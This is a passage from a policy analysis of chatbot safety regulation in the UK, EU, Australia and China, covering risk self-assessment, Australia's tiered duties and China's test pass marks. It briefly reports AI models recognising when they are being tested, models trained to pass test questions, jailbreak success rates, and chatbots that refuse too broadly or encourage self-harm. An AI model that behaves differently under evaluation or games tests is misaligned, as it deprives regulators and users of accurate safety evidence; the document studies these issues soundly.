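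Snap had also written in the earlier assessments that My AI posed an unmitigated high risk to children. If that was true, Snap should have consulted the ICO before launch. Snap replied that the statement was a mistake and had never been its view, and the ICO accepted its evidence. By Snap's own account, then, it had released the chatbot to teenagers with a risk assessment whose central conclusion about them was wrong.

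The ICO obtained a much better assessment without proving that My AI had harmed anyone. This is the main advantage of making the assessment itself a legal duty. But Snap completed an adequate version only after My AI had been available for almost nine months, although the assessment was meant to find problems before launch. The ICO also did not decide whether My AI complied with the rest of data protection law, so the outcome is not evidence that the chatbot was safe.

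### Why companies may rate themselves too low

A company that assesses its own product has a reason to choose a low rating, because a higher one can bring expensive duties. Ofcom's first review suggests this is a real problem. In 2025 it examined 104 assessments, and one major platform had rated itself low risk for every harm it analysed, according to the Molly Rose Foundation's *Risk assessments policy briefing* (2025). The foundation is a British suicide prevention charity that campaigns for stricter online safety rules. Wiggin adds that 69 of the records did not name the person responsible for online safety, and that some providers lacked specific evidence for their lower ratings.

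Some companies understated their risks, but one video games company rated itself high risk for illegal hate speech despite its moderation, because it had a large audience and many reports about voice chat. Ofcom praised the company for this. Inexperience may also explain some of the poor assessments, since this was the first year companies had to assess their risks.

A company can get a lower risk rating without writing anything false. Even if the original version of Paintbox had no filters, it would have none of the nine risk factors in Ofcom's table for child sexual abuse images. Those factors mostly concern who uses a service and how people share content, not what a model can generate. If nobody had found an illegal picture, perhaps because nobody had looked at the private ones, Paintbox would appear to meet the table's conditions for a low rating. Ofcom warns providers not to apply its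 tables mechanically and expects them to choose the higher level when the evidence is inconclusive, but the company decides, at least at first, whether its evidence is inconclusive.

Companies can also change how they describe a risk. In its 2025 report under the Digital Services Act, Meta moved hate speech into broader categories, according to Digital Watch's *US platforms signal political shift in DSA risk reports*. Such a change may be justified, but it makes it harder to tell whether a risk has grown since the previous year.

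Even an honest company will struggle to estimate likelihood for a new product, because it has no past incidents to count. Testing helps, but even a perfect result doesn't rule out many failures in real use. Suppose a provider runs 1,000 realistic conversations about self-harm and the chatbot gives no dangerous reply. A common rule of thumb puts the highest failure rate reasonably consistent with that result at three divided by the number of tests, or 0.3%. If users have 100,000 such conversations a month, as many as 300 could go wrong, which is far too many for a low rating when the harm is this severe. The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real use. If testers stop after ten messages and some users continue for hours, the true rate could be higher.

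### What researchers found, and what regulators reply

Outsiders can check some of this work in the EU, where very large services publish reports on their assessments. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Systemic Risk Assessment under the Digital Services Act* (2025) found that many of the first reports focused on content users posted and neglected the design of the service. Facebook's and Instagram's assessments, for example, discussed mental well-being but did not meaningfully consider how Meta's features could encourage harmful use.

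This weakness matters even more for generative AI. Facebook, Instagram and Snapchat all now include chatbots, whose replies come from the company's product, not from another user. An assessment focused mainly on harm in users' posts will barely cover a chatbot that flatters people or tries to keep them talking. Two civil society groups, Liberties and EPD, examined the second round of reports partly by asking whether companies traced risks to the structure of their services or only to misuse. The same question would be a good test of OpenAI's first assessment of ChatGPT.

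The Commission and national regulators published their own overview of the main risks in November 2025. They concluded that generative AI often worsened risks, including those to children and elections, according to Creatives Unite's *First DSA Report Points to Key Systemic Risks on Large Online Platforms* (2025). A critique of the overview, *Identifying and assessing systemic risks and mitigation measures* (2026), argues that regulators need to examine the companies' assessments critically and use research by academics and civil society. That seems right, because an overview that relies on companies' reports may repeat their omissions.

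Ofcom has responded to criticism of self-assessment by requiring companies to submit their risk assessments and sending back inadequate ones. *Pressing platforms to prioritise safety by design* (Ofcom, 2026) reports that the regulator told 11 platforms it had serious concerns, and that all of them submitted revised assessments or further information. Snapchat materially improved its assessment of illegal content after Ofcom's enforcement team intervened. Ofcom says this will oblige Snapchat to adopt a broad range of safety measures, so the quality of an assessment can affect what a company has to do for its users.

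In April 2026 Ofcom ordered 30 providers, covering 43 services, to submit their second-year risk assessments by 31 July. It has threatened enforcement action against those that have not made the necessary improvements. Collecting and reviewing assessments is practical for a few dozen companies but would be much harder for every small companion app. The first-year assessments that Ofcom reviewed, from large and small services, came to more than 10,000 pages. A small provider that expects nobody to read its assessment also has less reason to write an honest one.

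## How Australia turns a risk level into legal duties

In Australia, a provider that has rated the risks of its generative AI product can look up most of its duties in a table. Ofcom's codes also link safeguards to risk ratings, but the link is clearer in Australia's rules because they have a separate category for products that generate material.

### The standard and the code

Most standalone chatbots and image generators fall under both an industry standard for unlawful material, such as child sexual abuse images and instructions for terrorism, and an industry code for age-restricted material, which is mostly legal for adults and includes pornography. Both apply to "designated internet services", the category for websites and apps that don't fit any other category. Social networks and messaging services that contain a companion chatbot have duties under separate codes.

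According to eSafety, the Online Safety Act requires it to ask industry for draft codes before writing rules itself. In April 2022 it asked for codes on unlawful material. In 2023 it accepted drafts for six sections of the industry and rejected two, including the one for designated internet services. The commissioner, Inman Grant, said she expected companies to take "reasonable steps" to stop people storing and distributing unlawful material on their services, according to iTnews' *eSafety rejects two sectors' commitments to reduce illegal and harmful content*. eSafety then wrote its own rules. Its *Online Safety (Designated Internet Services—Class 1A and Class 1B Material) Industry Standard* has applied since 22 December 2024.

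For age-restricted material, industry's draft succeeded. eSafety's *Schedule 6* (2025), the industry-drafted code for designated internet services, has been in force since 9 March 2026. (The copy eSafety publishes still has a header marking it as a confidential draft of February 2025, but its clause numbers match those in eSafety's later guidance.)

### The gateway test

The strictest rules apply to a "high impact" generative AI service. Under the code, a service is high impact if it meets two conditions:

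- it uses machine learning models to enable a user to produce material;
- people could use it to generate material in a restricted category.

There is one exception. A service is not high impact if it has controls that make the risk of generating restricted material "immaterial".

The standard has the same test but a different threshold for the material. It counts material that Australia's classification system would refuse to classify, such as child sexual abuse material, and material it would rate X18+, which shows actual sex between adults. The code also counts some milder material, including high-impact nudity. An image generator that produces nudes but nothing more explicit could therefore be high impact under the code but not under the standard.

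Almost any chatbot or image generator can produce restricted material if a user tries hard enough, so most of the argument will be about what "immaterial" means. eSafety's *Online Safety Codes and Standards Regulatory Guidance* (2025) counts a risk as immaterial if its consequences would probably be minor or if there is a "very low likelihood" of it happening. eSafety adds that the consequences of generating restricted material are almost always significant, so a provider has to show that its product is very unlikely to generate it.

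eSafety does not say how low is "very low", or how a provider should count. Suppose an image generator receives a million requests a month, of which 10,000 ask for pornography, and its filters stop 99.9% of those. Ten pornographic pictures get through. Per request, the likelihood is one in 100,000, which sounds very low. But the service still produces pornography about every three days. eSafety's guidance refers to the likelihood of this happening "on the service", which suggests that the total matters. If so, a very popular product could fail the test with better filters than a small product that passes. eSafety does seem to think that a general-purpose model can pass, since it lists the safeguards that would be most effective, but it gives no example of a product that has.

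The gateway test doesn't depend on who uses the product, so a pornography generator with perfect age checks is still high impact. The provider considers children at the next stage, when it rates the risk.

### Five categories and five ratings

eSafety's *Consolidated Industry Codes of Practice for the Online Industry* (2025), the common terms for all the codes on age-restricted material, define five restricted categories for generative AI:

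- **Online pornography**: mainly sexually explicit images and video, including realistic fakes.
- **High-impact sexually explicit material**: material that describes sexual activity in a high-impact way. This can cover a chatbot's erotic role-play even if there are no pictures, unlike the UK's pornography rules.
- **Self-harm material**: material that encourages, promotes or gives instructions for suicide, deliberate self-injury or an eating disorder.
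- **High-impact violence material**: shocking, gratuitous or exploitative images of violence or gore that are real or presented as real.
- **Violence instruction material**: material that encourages, promotes or gives instructions for violence intended to kill or seriously injure someone.

The classification system would allow a much longer list, because its adult ratings also cover strong language, drug use and themes such as family breakdown. eSafety encouraged industry to aim the most substantial measures at material with growing evidence of harm, according to its *Overview of the Phase 2 Industry Codes* (2025). Swearing at a teenager will not by itself make a chatbot high impact.

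The provider of a high impact service rates each category of material separately, based on the risk that children in Australia will use the service to generate it. A high risk puts the service in Tier 1 for that category, a moderate risk in Tier 2 and a low risk in Tier 3. If the product's main purpose is to generate a category of material, it is automatically in Tier 1 for that category and the provider skips the assessment. For example, a pornography generator is in Tier 1 for pornography, but its provider must still assess the other categories.

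The provider must record its method and reasons, and have people with relevant skills carry out the assessment. Where relevant, it must consider users' ages, how many children have active accounts, likely changes to the service and the safeguards already in place. The code doesn't define high, moderate or low, but eSafety advises providers to choose the higher tier when a service seems to fall between two.

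### What each tier requires

These are the main duties of a high impact generative AI service under the code:

| Duty | Tier 1 | Tier 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Age assurance before access | Required, where feasible and practicable | Required unless the provider chooses prevention |
| Prevention, testing and adjustment | Not required | Required unless the provider chooses age assurance |
| Tools for reporting harmful material | Required, within the product's interface | Required |
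| Enough skilled safety staff | Required | Required |
| Telling eSafety about significant changes | Required | Required |
| Considering new safeguards before a change that raises the risk | Required | Not required |
| Referring unresolved complaints about compliance to eSafety | Required | Not required |
| Yearly review of how reports are handled | Required | Not required |
| Reporting on compliance when eSafety asks | Required | Required |

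In Tier 1, the provider must check users' ages before giving them access, and keep children out. It can apply the check to the whole product or only to the part that generates the restricted material. Asking users to type in their age is not enough. The provider must also test and monitor whether its checks keep working.

In Tier 2, a provider can avoid age checks if it has systems that prevent the product from generating the restricted material, regularly tests its models for that risk, and promptly adjusts the models or adds safeguards after a test. For example, if testers find that a chatbot gives starvation diets to users who claim to be writing a novel, the provider might retrain the model or add a filter for such requests.

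The duties on staff and reporting leave providers some discretion. A provider must have access to enough people with the right skills, but the code sets no minimum number. Reporting tools must be easy to find and use, and the provider must train the people who respond to reports. When a change to a product is likely to have a material effect on the risk, the provider must inform eSafety in writing. Guidance recommends, but does not require, doing this before announcing a change that increases the risk. The provider can withhold confidential information.

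Tier 1 providers have more duties than Tier 2 providers, but once they have effective age checks, the code does not oblige them to stop their chatbots from encouraging an adult to commit suicide. This limit is deliberate, because the code's main purpose is to protect children, but it leaves a distressed 19-year-old with little more than a page of safety information with contacts for counselling services.

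Tier 3 services have none of the duties in the table. A generative product outside the high impact category must still tell eSafety about changes that significantly alter the risk of children generating pornography or self-harm material. Oddly, the code has no matching duty for a high impact service in Tier 3, although the standard requires notice of many of the same changes.

### Duties for unlawful material

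Under the standard, all high impact generative AI services have the same core duties, whether or not children use them. The standard doesn't require these services to do an initial risk assessment, and it doesn't sort them into tiers. This makes sense for child sexual abuse material, because no risk tier would justify letting a product generate it.

A high impact service must prevent its AI features from generating child sexual exploitation material or material that promotes terrorism. Like a Tier 2 provider under the code, its provider must regularly test the models and adjust them afterwards, but here it has no alternative. It must also:

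- detect child sexual abuse material automatically in training data, prompts and outputs, and take appropriate action;
- make the model's output distinguishable from other material, for example by embedding a record of its origin;
- show a prominent warning to users in Australia who look for images of child sexual abuse;
- notify eSafety when it decides on a change to the product's features, unless it reasonably believes the change won't significantly raise the risk of generating high impact material.

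Services with at least a million monthly users in Australia must also invest each year in better ways to detect and disrupt such material.

The provider of a small app built on another company's model may be unable to access the training data or retrain the model. According to a note in the standard, a provider in this position will have to rely on the other measures available to it. That is realistic, but it means a provider can choose a model it cannot inspect and then have fewer ways to make it safe.

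### Sites that distribute models

Some websites let people upload and download models rather than chat with them. Someone can download an image model, alter it to produce child sexual abuse material and run it on a home computer, where the website's operator can't see what it generates. Both sets of rules therefore give these "model distribution platforms" lighter duties, with no initial risk assessment or age checks.

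Under the standard, a platform's terms must require anyone who uploads a model to have taken appropriate steps to minimise the risk that people will use it to generate child sexual exploitation or pro-terror material. If the platform learns that people are using a model this way, it must take appropriate action, such as limiting access to the model. It must also have systems to deter and disrupt such use, and a way for users to report models. When eSafety asks for a compliance report, the platform must state how many models it found in breach of these terms.

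The code requires less. A platform must tell its customers to obey Australian content laws, enforce that rule and let people contact it about breaches. An email address is enough to meet the contact requirement.

Australia's rules don't require a site such as Hugging Face to assess every model it hosts, but the site must act on what it learns. The weakness is that a platform doesn't count as a high impact generative AI service even if visitors can run a model on the site itself. The platform could then see the prompts and filter the pictures, so the main reason for treating it leniently no longer applies.

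### A companion app, step by step

Suppose a company offers Juno, a companion app with 40,000 monthly users in Australia. Juno's characters chat, play romantic partners and send pictures of themselves. Users type in their own age, and the company estimates that 6,000 of them are under 18. The app runs on another company's models, and its only safeguard is a list of banned words.

1. **Find the rules.** Juno's users can't contact each other, so the app is not a social network or a messaging service. It is a designated internet service, and both the standard and the code apply.
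2. **Apply the gateway test.** The company's testers easily get explicit pictures and erotic role-play. The risk is nowhere near immaterial, so Juno is high impact under both sets of rules.
3. **Meet the standard.** The company must prevent Juno from generating child sexual exploitation and pro-terror material, and carry out the other core duties, however low it thinks the risk is.
4. **Rate the five categories.** Pornography and sexually explicit text are high risks. Companionship is Juno's main purpose, so neither rating is automatic, but the test results leave little doubt. In 200 test conversations about self-harm, the chatbot encouraged it three times. The company calls this a moderate risk, though eSafety might well call it high. The risk of violent instructions seems to fall between low and moderate, so the company follows eSafety's advice and chooses moderate. Juno's picture generator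 makes only portraits and never produced gore in testing, so that risk is low.
5. **Look up the duties.** Juno is in Tier 1 for the two sexual categories and needs age assurance for them. For self-harm and violent instructions, both Tier 2, the company can choose between age assurance and prevention.

The company could put only the sexual content behind an age check and run the prevention programme for the Tier 2 categories. But if it closes the whole app to under-18s, one age check meets the central duty in all four categories. This is the cheaper choice, and many companies will probably make it. Character.AI has already closed its chat function to under-18s. The code makes excluding children simpler than building a version that is safe for them, though it does not require companies to exclude them.

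Now suppose the company wants to keep its teenage users. It stops Juno from making explicit pictures, and it adds and tests classifiers that check prompts and replies. Some sexual role-play and an occasional bad reply about self-harm still get through. With much more work, the company might make all five kinds of material very unlikely.

| Category | Original Juno | With filters | With very strong safeguards |
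|---|---|---|---|
| Online pornography | Tier 1 | Tier 3 | Immaterial risk |
| Sexually explicit text | Tier 1 | Tier 2 | Immaterial risk |
| Self-harm material | Tier 2 | Tier 2 | Immaterial risk |
| High-impact violence | Tier 3 | Tier 3 | Immaterial risk |
| Violence instructions | Tier 2 | Tier 3 | Immaterial risk |
| **Is age assurance compulsory?** | Yes | No, if the company prevents the Tier 2 material | No |

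With filters, Juno no longer needs age checks, but the company must keep working to prevent sexual text and self-harm content, testing for them and adjusting the product. Juno leaves the high impact category only if very strong safeguards make all five risks immaterial, so a weak self-harm filter alone would keep it there. If Juno did leave, the company would do an ordinary risk assessment under each set of rules. If the risks were low, it would have to do little more than keep records, give eSafety documents on request and notify it of certain changes.

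Age checks can also lower the risk ratings, because the ratings concern children and the provider has to take existing safeguards into account. If the original Juno had excellent age checks, its company could argue that every risk was low and that no Tier 1 duty applied, not even the duty to have age checks. The company could not safely drop the checks, because that would put Juno back in a higher tier and require a new assessment. But it might avoid other Tier 1 duties, such as the yearly review. eSafety would probably resist this reading, and a clearer code would rate the risk before counting age checks.

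### Too broad, too vague or too narrow

The phrase "uses machine learning models to enable an end-user to produce material" could literally describe a photo editor or a writing assistant. A product that can help a novelist with an explicit scene may be high impact unless its safeguards make the risk immaterial. The definition therefore depends heavily on this exception, which is the least precise part of the test.

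Woodhull Freedom Foundation's *Submission to the Consolidated Industry Codes of Practice for the Online Industry* (2024) argued that the draft codes must protect adults' lawful sexual expression, and objected to people having to reveal their identity to platforms and other companies. The final code doesn't forbid adults from generating legal pornography. But a Tier 2 provider must either check ages or block restricted material for everyone, so adults may lose access to legal material because blocking it is cheaper. The concern about lawful expression therefore has some force, particularly for small companies.

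The common terms soften these effects. A provider can consider privacy, freedom of expression and its own size when deciding which steps are reasonable. One piece of restricted material on a service does not by itself prove a breach, nor does classifying something differently from eSafety. This flexibility is fairer to honest companies, but it also makes the rules harder to enforce against companies that try to evade them.

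The vagueness of "immaterial" is harder to defend. A company could meet a fixed number by choosing easy test prompts, but eSafety could publish worked examples of products that pass and fail, and say whether it counts failures per request or across the service. The boundary of self-harm material also seems to have been unclear, since the eSafety Commissioner consulted experts about it in December 2025, three months before the code took effect.

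Vague wording matters more because companies are the first to apply it to their own products. A provider that decides it is outside the high impact category doesn't have to tell eSafety. eSafety can ask for its reasons, and the code's criteria, not the company's opinion, determine the product's risk profile. But eSafety has to know which companies to ask. Telecompaper's *eSafety Commissioner calls for greater technical scrutiny of online platforms* reports that in November 2026 Inman Grant argued that company policies and assurances cannot establish whether safeguards work, and called for stronger powers to examine AI systems independently. The immaterial risk test is one example of why she would want those powers, since companies apply it first.

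The five categories are also too narrow to cover emotional dependence, which Parliament has begun to address. It passed a Digital Duty of Care on 25 November 2026, according to Children of the Digital Age's *Australia Makes Technology Companies Responsible for Preventing Online Harm* (2026). Telecompaper's *Australia tightens digital safety rules with new AI chatbot restrictions* reports that the lower house had amended the bill so that services must protect children from chatbots built to imitate emotional closeness and to make users rely on them instead of on other people. Children may still use chatbots under the amendment.

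### Who should draft the rules

Companies know what their products can do and which safeguards are practical. Inman Grant made this case when she registered the remaining codes, saying that codes drafted "by industry, for industry" let the public be confident that the industry itself considers the measures proportionate and feasible, according to eSafety's *New industry codes seek to take on AI chatbots that encourage suicide*. A company would also find it awkward to argue in court that a measure its own industry association had agreed to was not feasible.

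Companies that write their own rules may make them too easy, but eSafety could credibly threaten to impose its own. In June 2025, eSafety reported that it had asked industry to strengthen several drafts, and that one of its main concerns was the limited reach of the measures on companion chatbots. It also reported that Inman Grant said she would write mandatory standards if the drafts still fell short. Industry knew she meant it because she had already written such standards for unlawful material.

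Neither method was clearly faster. eSafety took about a year to produce its standard on unlawful material after rejecting industry's draft. Industry's code on age-restricted material took 14 months from eSafety's request to registration, including several extensions. The process took longest when eSafety had to replace a failed industry draft with its own standard, which took effect 32 months after eSafety first asked for a code.

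The two texts also suggest that industry drafting worked partly because the regulator had drafted first. The code's gateway test and its duties to prevent, test and adjust closely follow the wording of eSafety's standard. Where they differ, the code is usually easier on companies. It lets them rate their own products, use age checks as an alternative to prevention, and leave confidential information out of their notices to eSafety. Some of this leniency is reasonable, because the code mostly concerns material that adults may legally see. But the confidentiality exception is hard to justify on those grounds, because the regulator needs to understand a risky change whether the material is illegal or only unsuitable for children.

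## Test questions and pass marks

Australia's rules require a provider to show that its product is very unlikely to generate restricted material, but don't specify how unlikely. Chinese providers must test their models with risky questions and get acceptable answers at least 90% of the time.

The 90% rule dates from *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), a technical document better known as TC260-003, from SAC/TC260, China's national standards committee for cybersecurity. A fuller national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025. Its text, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), from the State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, lists Baidu, Alibaba, Huawei and DeepSeek among its drafters, so the industry helped to write its own rules, as it did in Australia.

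### What Chinese providers test

Testing starts with the training data. Before collecting data from a source, such as a website, a provider must check a random sample and reject the source if more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy". This term covers 29 of the standard's 31 risks, from inciting subversion to invading someone's privacy. After collecting the data, the provider checks another sample, then filters everything before training.

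To test the model itself, the provider writes a bank of at least 2,000 questions. The bank must cover all 31 risks, every language the product supports and every kind of output, and the provider must update it at least once a month. People judge the answers to at least 1,000 questions drawn at random, and software judges the answers to another random sample of the same size. In each sample, at least 90% of the answers must be judged acceptable.

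Two further tests concern refusals. The first uses questions that the model should refuse, such as requests for extremist propaganda, and the second uses questions that it should answer, on subjects including China's political system, history and ethnic groups, as well as gender and health. Without the second test, a chatbot could get a perfect safety score by refusing everything, and a cautious provider might well make it refuse any question about Chinese politics. The provider of a specialised product can leave irrelevant subjects out of the second test but must then add them to the first, so a cooking chatbot might have to refuse a question about the Ming dynasty.

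| What the provider tests | Smallest sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Each source of training data, before and after collection | Not fixed | At most 5% illegal or unhealthy |
| Filtered training data, checked by people | 4,000 items of each type, such as text or images | At least 96% acceptable |
| Filtered training data, checked by software | 10% of the data of each type | At least 98% acceptable |
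| Answers to risky questions | 1,000 questions for people and 1,000 for software | At least 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | At most 5% refused |

The 5% limit on sources and the 90% mark for answers are in the main text of the standard. The other figures are in an appendix labelled "for reference", so they have less formal weight.

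A pass mark that allows one bad answer in ten is less alarming than it sounds, because the questions are meant to provoke bad answers and ordinary users should see far fewer. The mark also applies to the model's raw output, before any filter in the product has blocked anything. The drawback of testing raw output is that the main test doesn't measure the product people use.

A more serious weakness is that the 90% pass mark applies to the average across very different harms. The bank needs only 20 questions on harm to people's physical or mental health, which includes encouragement of suicide. If a provider writes only the minimum, about ten of these questions will appear in a random draw of 1,000. A chatbot that encouraged suicide in answer to all ten, and made no other mistakes, would score 99%. It might also pass the refusal tests, because they need only cover the first two groups of risks,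 which are mainly about politics, public order and discrimination. A separate pass mark for each harm would fix this.

### From the test to the filing

The letters "GB/T" mark a standard as recommended, meaning it is formally voluntary, but the filing system gives it practical force. Article 17 of China's Interim Measures requires a security assessment and a filing from any provider whose service could shape public opinion or mobilise people, which in practice covers most public chatbots. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, describes TC260-003 as setting a clear standard for that assessment. The new standard also supports filing.

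A provider tests its model, or hires someone to do so, and submits a report of the results to the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China, along with supporting material such as its blocked keywords and test questions. That office reviews the filing and passes it to the national office, which publishes a list of services that have completed the process. A company that builds an app on a listed model can usually go through a simpler registration.

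The Financial Times reported in July 2024 that officials were putting their own questions to companies' models rather than relying only on the providers' own scores. One company told the newspaper that it had failed the first time without getting a clear reason, and that the process took months. Published pass marks are supposed to let a company know where it stands, but this company evidently could not tell from them.

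Providers file before public release, which makes the Chinese system stricter than most others at that stage. It is less certain how strictly they follow the rest of the standard. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, the US research centre that translated the standard, says it is unclear how well the stricter measures can be enforced when Chinese companies compete so fiercely and replace their models so quickly.

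### What 1,000 questions can prove

Suppose a model gives acceptable answers to 900 of 1,000 questions. A different random sample of questions would probably produce a slightly different score. The usual measure of this variation, the standard error, is the square root of 0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 1,000, or about 0.95 percentage points. About 95% of samples fall within two standard errors of the true rate, so the model's true rate on questions like these is probably between 88% and 92%.

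A model with a true rate of 89% should fail a test with a 90% pass mark, but it would pass on about one random sample of questions in six. If its provider took three samples and reported the best score, the chance of a pass would rise above 40%. A regulator could choose the sample itself, or require a score of about 92%, which would make it fairly certain that the true rate was above 90%.

A model that gets a perfect score on 1,000 questions could still fail up to 0.3% of the time, by the same rule of thumb that applies to a provider's risk assessment. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of 1,000 good answers in a row is (1 − p)^1000, which drops to 5% when p reaches about 0.3%. At that rate, there would be 30,000 failures in 10 million similar conversations. To show that a model fails less than once in a million conversations, a provider would need about three million tests without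 a failure.

The test gives much weaker evidence about a single harm. Ten good answers out of ten on harm to health would not rule out a failure rate of 25%. Even 1,000 good answers out of 1,000 would not rule out a rate of about 0.3%. OpenAI estimates that roughly 1.2 million ChatGPT users a week show signs of suicidal planning. If each of them had one such conversation, a 0.3% failure rate would mean about 3,600 failures a week.

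Providers can run very large tests cheaply if software judges the answers, but the software makes mistakes. If it wrongly flags one safe answer in 200, a perfect model will appear to fail 0.5% of the time. Missed failures are worse because nobody goes back to check the answers the software passed. When failures are rare, errors in judging can easily affect the result more than the number of questions does.

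### How real conversations differ from test questions

Real conversations do not resemble a random draw from the question bank, so the assumption behind all of this arithmetic is false. The most obvious difference is length. A test question is usually one message with one reply, but a distressed person may talk to a chatbot all night, and its safety training becomes less reliable as the conversation goes on.

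Some researchers now test long conversations. *AI safety gaps* (Fried and Mills, 2026) reports that Transluce, a San Francisco nonprofit, simulated more than 50,000 of them between dozens of AI models and users with suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania. To make the simulations realistic, AI companies scanned a week of their users' chats and gave Transluce anonymised patterns. Leading models were less likely than earlier versions to encourage suicide explicitly or to reinforce delusions. But most were still too willing to help with tasks such as writing a farewell note, even when the user's distress was apparent. A test with single questions would probably miss this, because a request for help with a farewell note looks harmless without the earlier messages.

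A second problem is that people who want forbidden material keep rephrasing their requests until one works, and then tell others. MLCommons, an industry consortium that develops AI tests, found that all 39 models it tested scored lower on safety under "jailbreak" attacks than in ordinary tests. These attacks use wording designed to get around safeguards.

A low failure rate gives little protection against someone who can keep trying. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, run by the AI testing company Gray Swan, puts the chance that a single attack seeking help with chemical weapons succeeds against GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's current flagship model, at 1.4%. If every attempt had the same independent chance, someone who made 50 attempts would have about a 50% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, because attackers learn from their failures, and this probably improves their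 chances.

Test scores also go out of date when a provider changes its model. China's standard requires a provider to repeat its own safety assessment after an "important" update, but doesn't define "important". A small change to make a chatbot friendlier could also make it more sycophantic, and the provider might not consider the change important enough for a new assessment.

Finally, providers can train for the test. China's standard suggests using a bank of risky questions to improve a model and then testing it again. This is a sensible way to fix known faults, but a rising score may only show that the model has learned those questions. Monthly updates to the bank help a little. Some models can also recognise when someone is testing them, which makes it harder to know whether a good result would carry over to ordinary use. Anthropic reported in 2025 that Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes recognised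 tests.

### Benchmarks and toolkits

Outside China, most standardised safety tests are voluntary. One of the best known is AILuminate, which MLCommons designed for general-purpose chatbots. It covers 12 kinds of hazard, including child sexual exploitation, self-harm, hate and unqualified medical advice. Each language has 12,000 public questions for practice and 12,000 private ones for the official test. Keeping the official questions private makes it harder for a company to train its model on them.

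Most AILuminate grades compare a product with a reference system. MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* explains that this reference combines two small, freely downloadable models that did well on the test. A system with between half and one and a half times as many bad answers as the reference gets "Good", and one with less than half as many gets "Very Good". Only the top grade, "Excellent", has a fixed pass mark of fewer than 0.1% bad answers. China's main test allows up to 10%, but the two figures aren't directly comparable because the questions and the rules for judging answers differ.

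No system earned "Excellent" in the first round, which covered models from 2024. GPT-4o, then OpenAI's main model, got "Good", and Claude 3.5 Sonnet got "Very Good". Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) noted that several frontier models had received "Good" or "Very Good". MLCommons warns that the test questions are artificial, that the results have substantial uncertainty and that a good grade does not mean a system is free of risk. The test also leaves out conversations of more than one turn.

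Other testers use the same idea as China's two refusal tests. On 1 December 2026, the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis launched an index that rewards models for refusing harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. Its *Toward a safer future* (2026) describes the index as combining four public tests with a new one that checks whether refusals hold up against common tricks.

Some governments provide the tools for testing and leave the pass mark to the company. The UK's AI Security Institute publishes Inspect, free software for running tests on models. In Singapore, the government-backed AI Verify Foundation released a similar toolkit, Project Moonshot, in 2024, which combines benchmarks with red-teaming. Singapore has also drafted a starter kit for testing whole apps, which covers invented answers, undesirable content, leaks of confidential data and resistance to manipulative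 prompts. Testing the app is closer to what users experience than testing the raw model, but it takes more work because a bank's help desk and a companion chatbot need different questions. In 2025 Singapore ran a pilot that paired 17 organisations using generative AI with 16 specialist testers, and one lesson was that companies should not expect to find suitable test data ready-made.

### Why other regulators set no number

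Ofcom, eSafety and the European Commission have not set a general pass mark for chatbots, and the design of their rules suggests why. The same duties apply to very different services, and a mark that suits a homework assistant may be far too lenient for a companion app popular with lonely teenagers. Australia's codes also allow for a provider's size and its users' privacy, which a single percentage cannot do. A pass mark could also discourage further improvement, since a company that had reached a required 90% would have little legal reason to aim for 99%.

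A numerical pass mark would be hard to defend for some harms, such as AI-generated child sexual abuse images. No minister wants to announce an acceptable rate for such images, and in many countries testers could not lawfully measure that rate without special permission.

These are good reasons, but someone still has to decide how much risk is acceptable. Without a number, the company decides first, and a regulator or a court may decide differently years later. *Guardrails for growth* was published in November 2026 by the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, a committee of British MPs. The report is mainly about the most capable models, but it lists missing definitions of acceptable harm and risk thresholds as the first of ten gaps in the UK's framework. The committee wants the government, accountable to Parliament, to decide which risks society should accept. It also objects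 that the UK does not require evidence of safety before release.

### Testing chatbots like goods

In the same month, UK MPs and peers called for chatbots to be safety tested, as goods are. *UK Government Urged to Pull AI Teddies From Shelves* (Mortimer, 2026) reports that a separate group of 52 MPs and peers wanted toys with built-in chatbots taken off sale until proven safe. In one test, a toy had repeated a tester's request for a child to jump off a balcony.

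The comparison with goods is appealing because it makes the company responsible for checking that the product is safe. Parents aren't expected to test whether a teddy bear's eyes come off. The comparison also fits toys well in law, because a talking bear is a physical product, while UK product law may not cover a standalone app.

The standard "proven safe" is harder to apply to a chatbot inside a teddy bear than to the bear itself. A laboratory can pull on a bear's eyes with a fixed force and assume that every bear from the same production line will behave in much the same way. The chatbot may answer the same child differently tomorrow, and the company can change its model overnight. Someone would therefore have to choose a maximum failure rate, and "proven safe" would mean something like failing less often than that in tests that resemble a child's real conversations, with a new test after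 each significant change.

Treating chatbots like goods would not necessarily lead to independent testing. British toy makers, for example, can often assess their own products if they follow the recognised standards. If MPs want someone other than the company to test chatbots, they would have to require it by law.

### Pass marks or open-ended duties

With a fixed pass mark, a small company knows what it has to do, people can compare products, and an official can spot a failure without proving that the company acted unreasonably. An open-ended duty, such as Australia's duty to take reasonable steps, can cover harms that nobody foresaw when the rules were written. But compliance with it is hard to check, as eSafety found when it asked four companion apps how often their safety tools were wrong and got hardly any usable figures.

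Pass marks work best where most people would agree on what a bad answer is. A chatbot that gives a suicidal user a method has failed, whatever the context. Emotional dependence is much harder to test this way, because it can develop without any single reply being wrong, and China has written separate rules for human-like chatbots. Even China's technical standard relies on open-ended duties for much of what happens after launch. For example, it requires enough monitoring staff for the scale of the service but doesn't specify a number.

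A regulator can combine a test with a general duty to keep users safe if a pass and a failure have different legal effects. It could write its own questions, keep them secret, set a separate pass mark for each serious harm and include long conversations. Failing would be strong evidence that a provider had broken that duty, but passing would not be a defence if the product later harmed people in a way the test had missed. Providers would lose some of the certainty that makes a pass mark attractive to them, but they would have much less reason to train their products only to pass the test.

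## Duties to protect children and people in distress

Since late 2025, lawmakers in the United States and China have begun to tell chatbot companies which protective features to build, such as a helpline notice or a time limit. *Chatbot laws* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) counted eleven US states with chatbot laws by June 2026. Arizona's governor had just vetoed a similar bill, and Hawaii's legislature had sent one to its governor (MultiState, *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws*, 2026).

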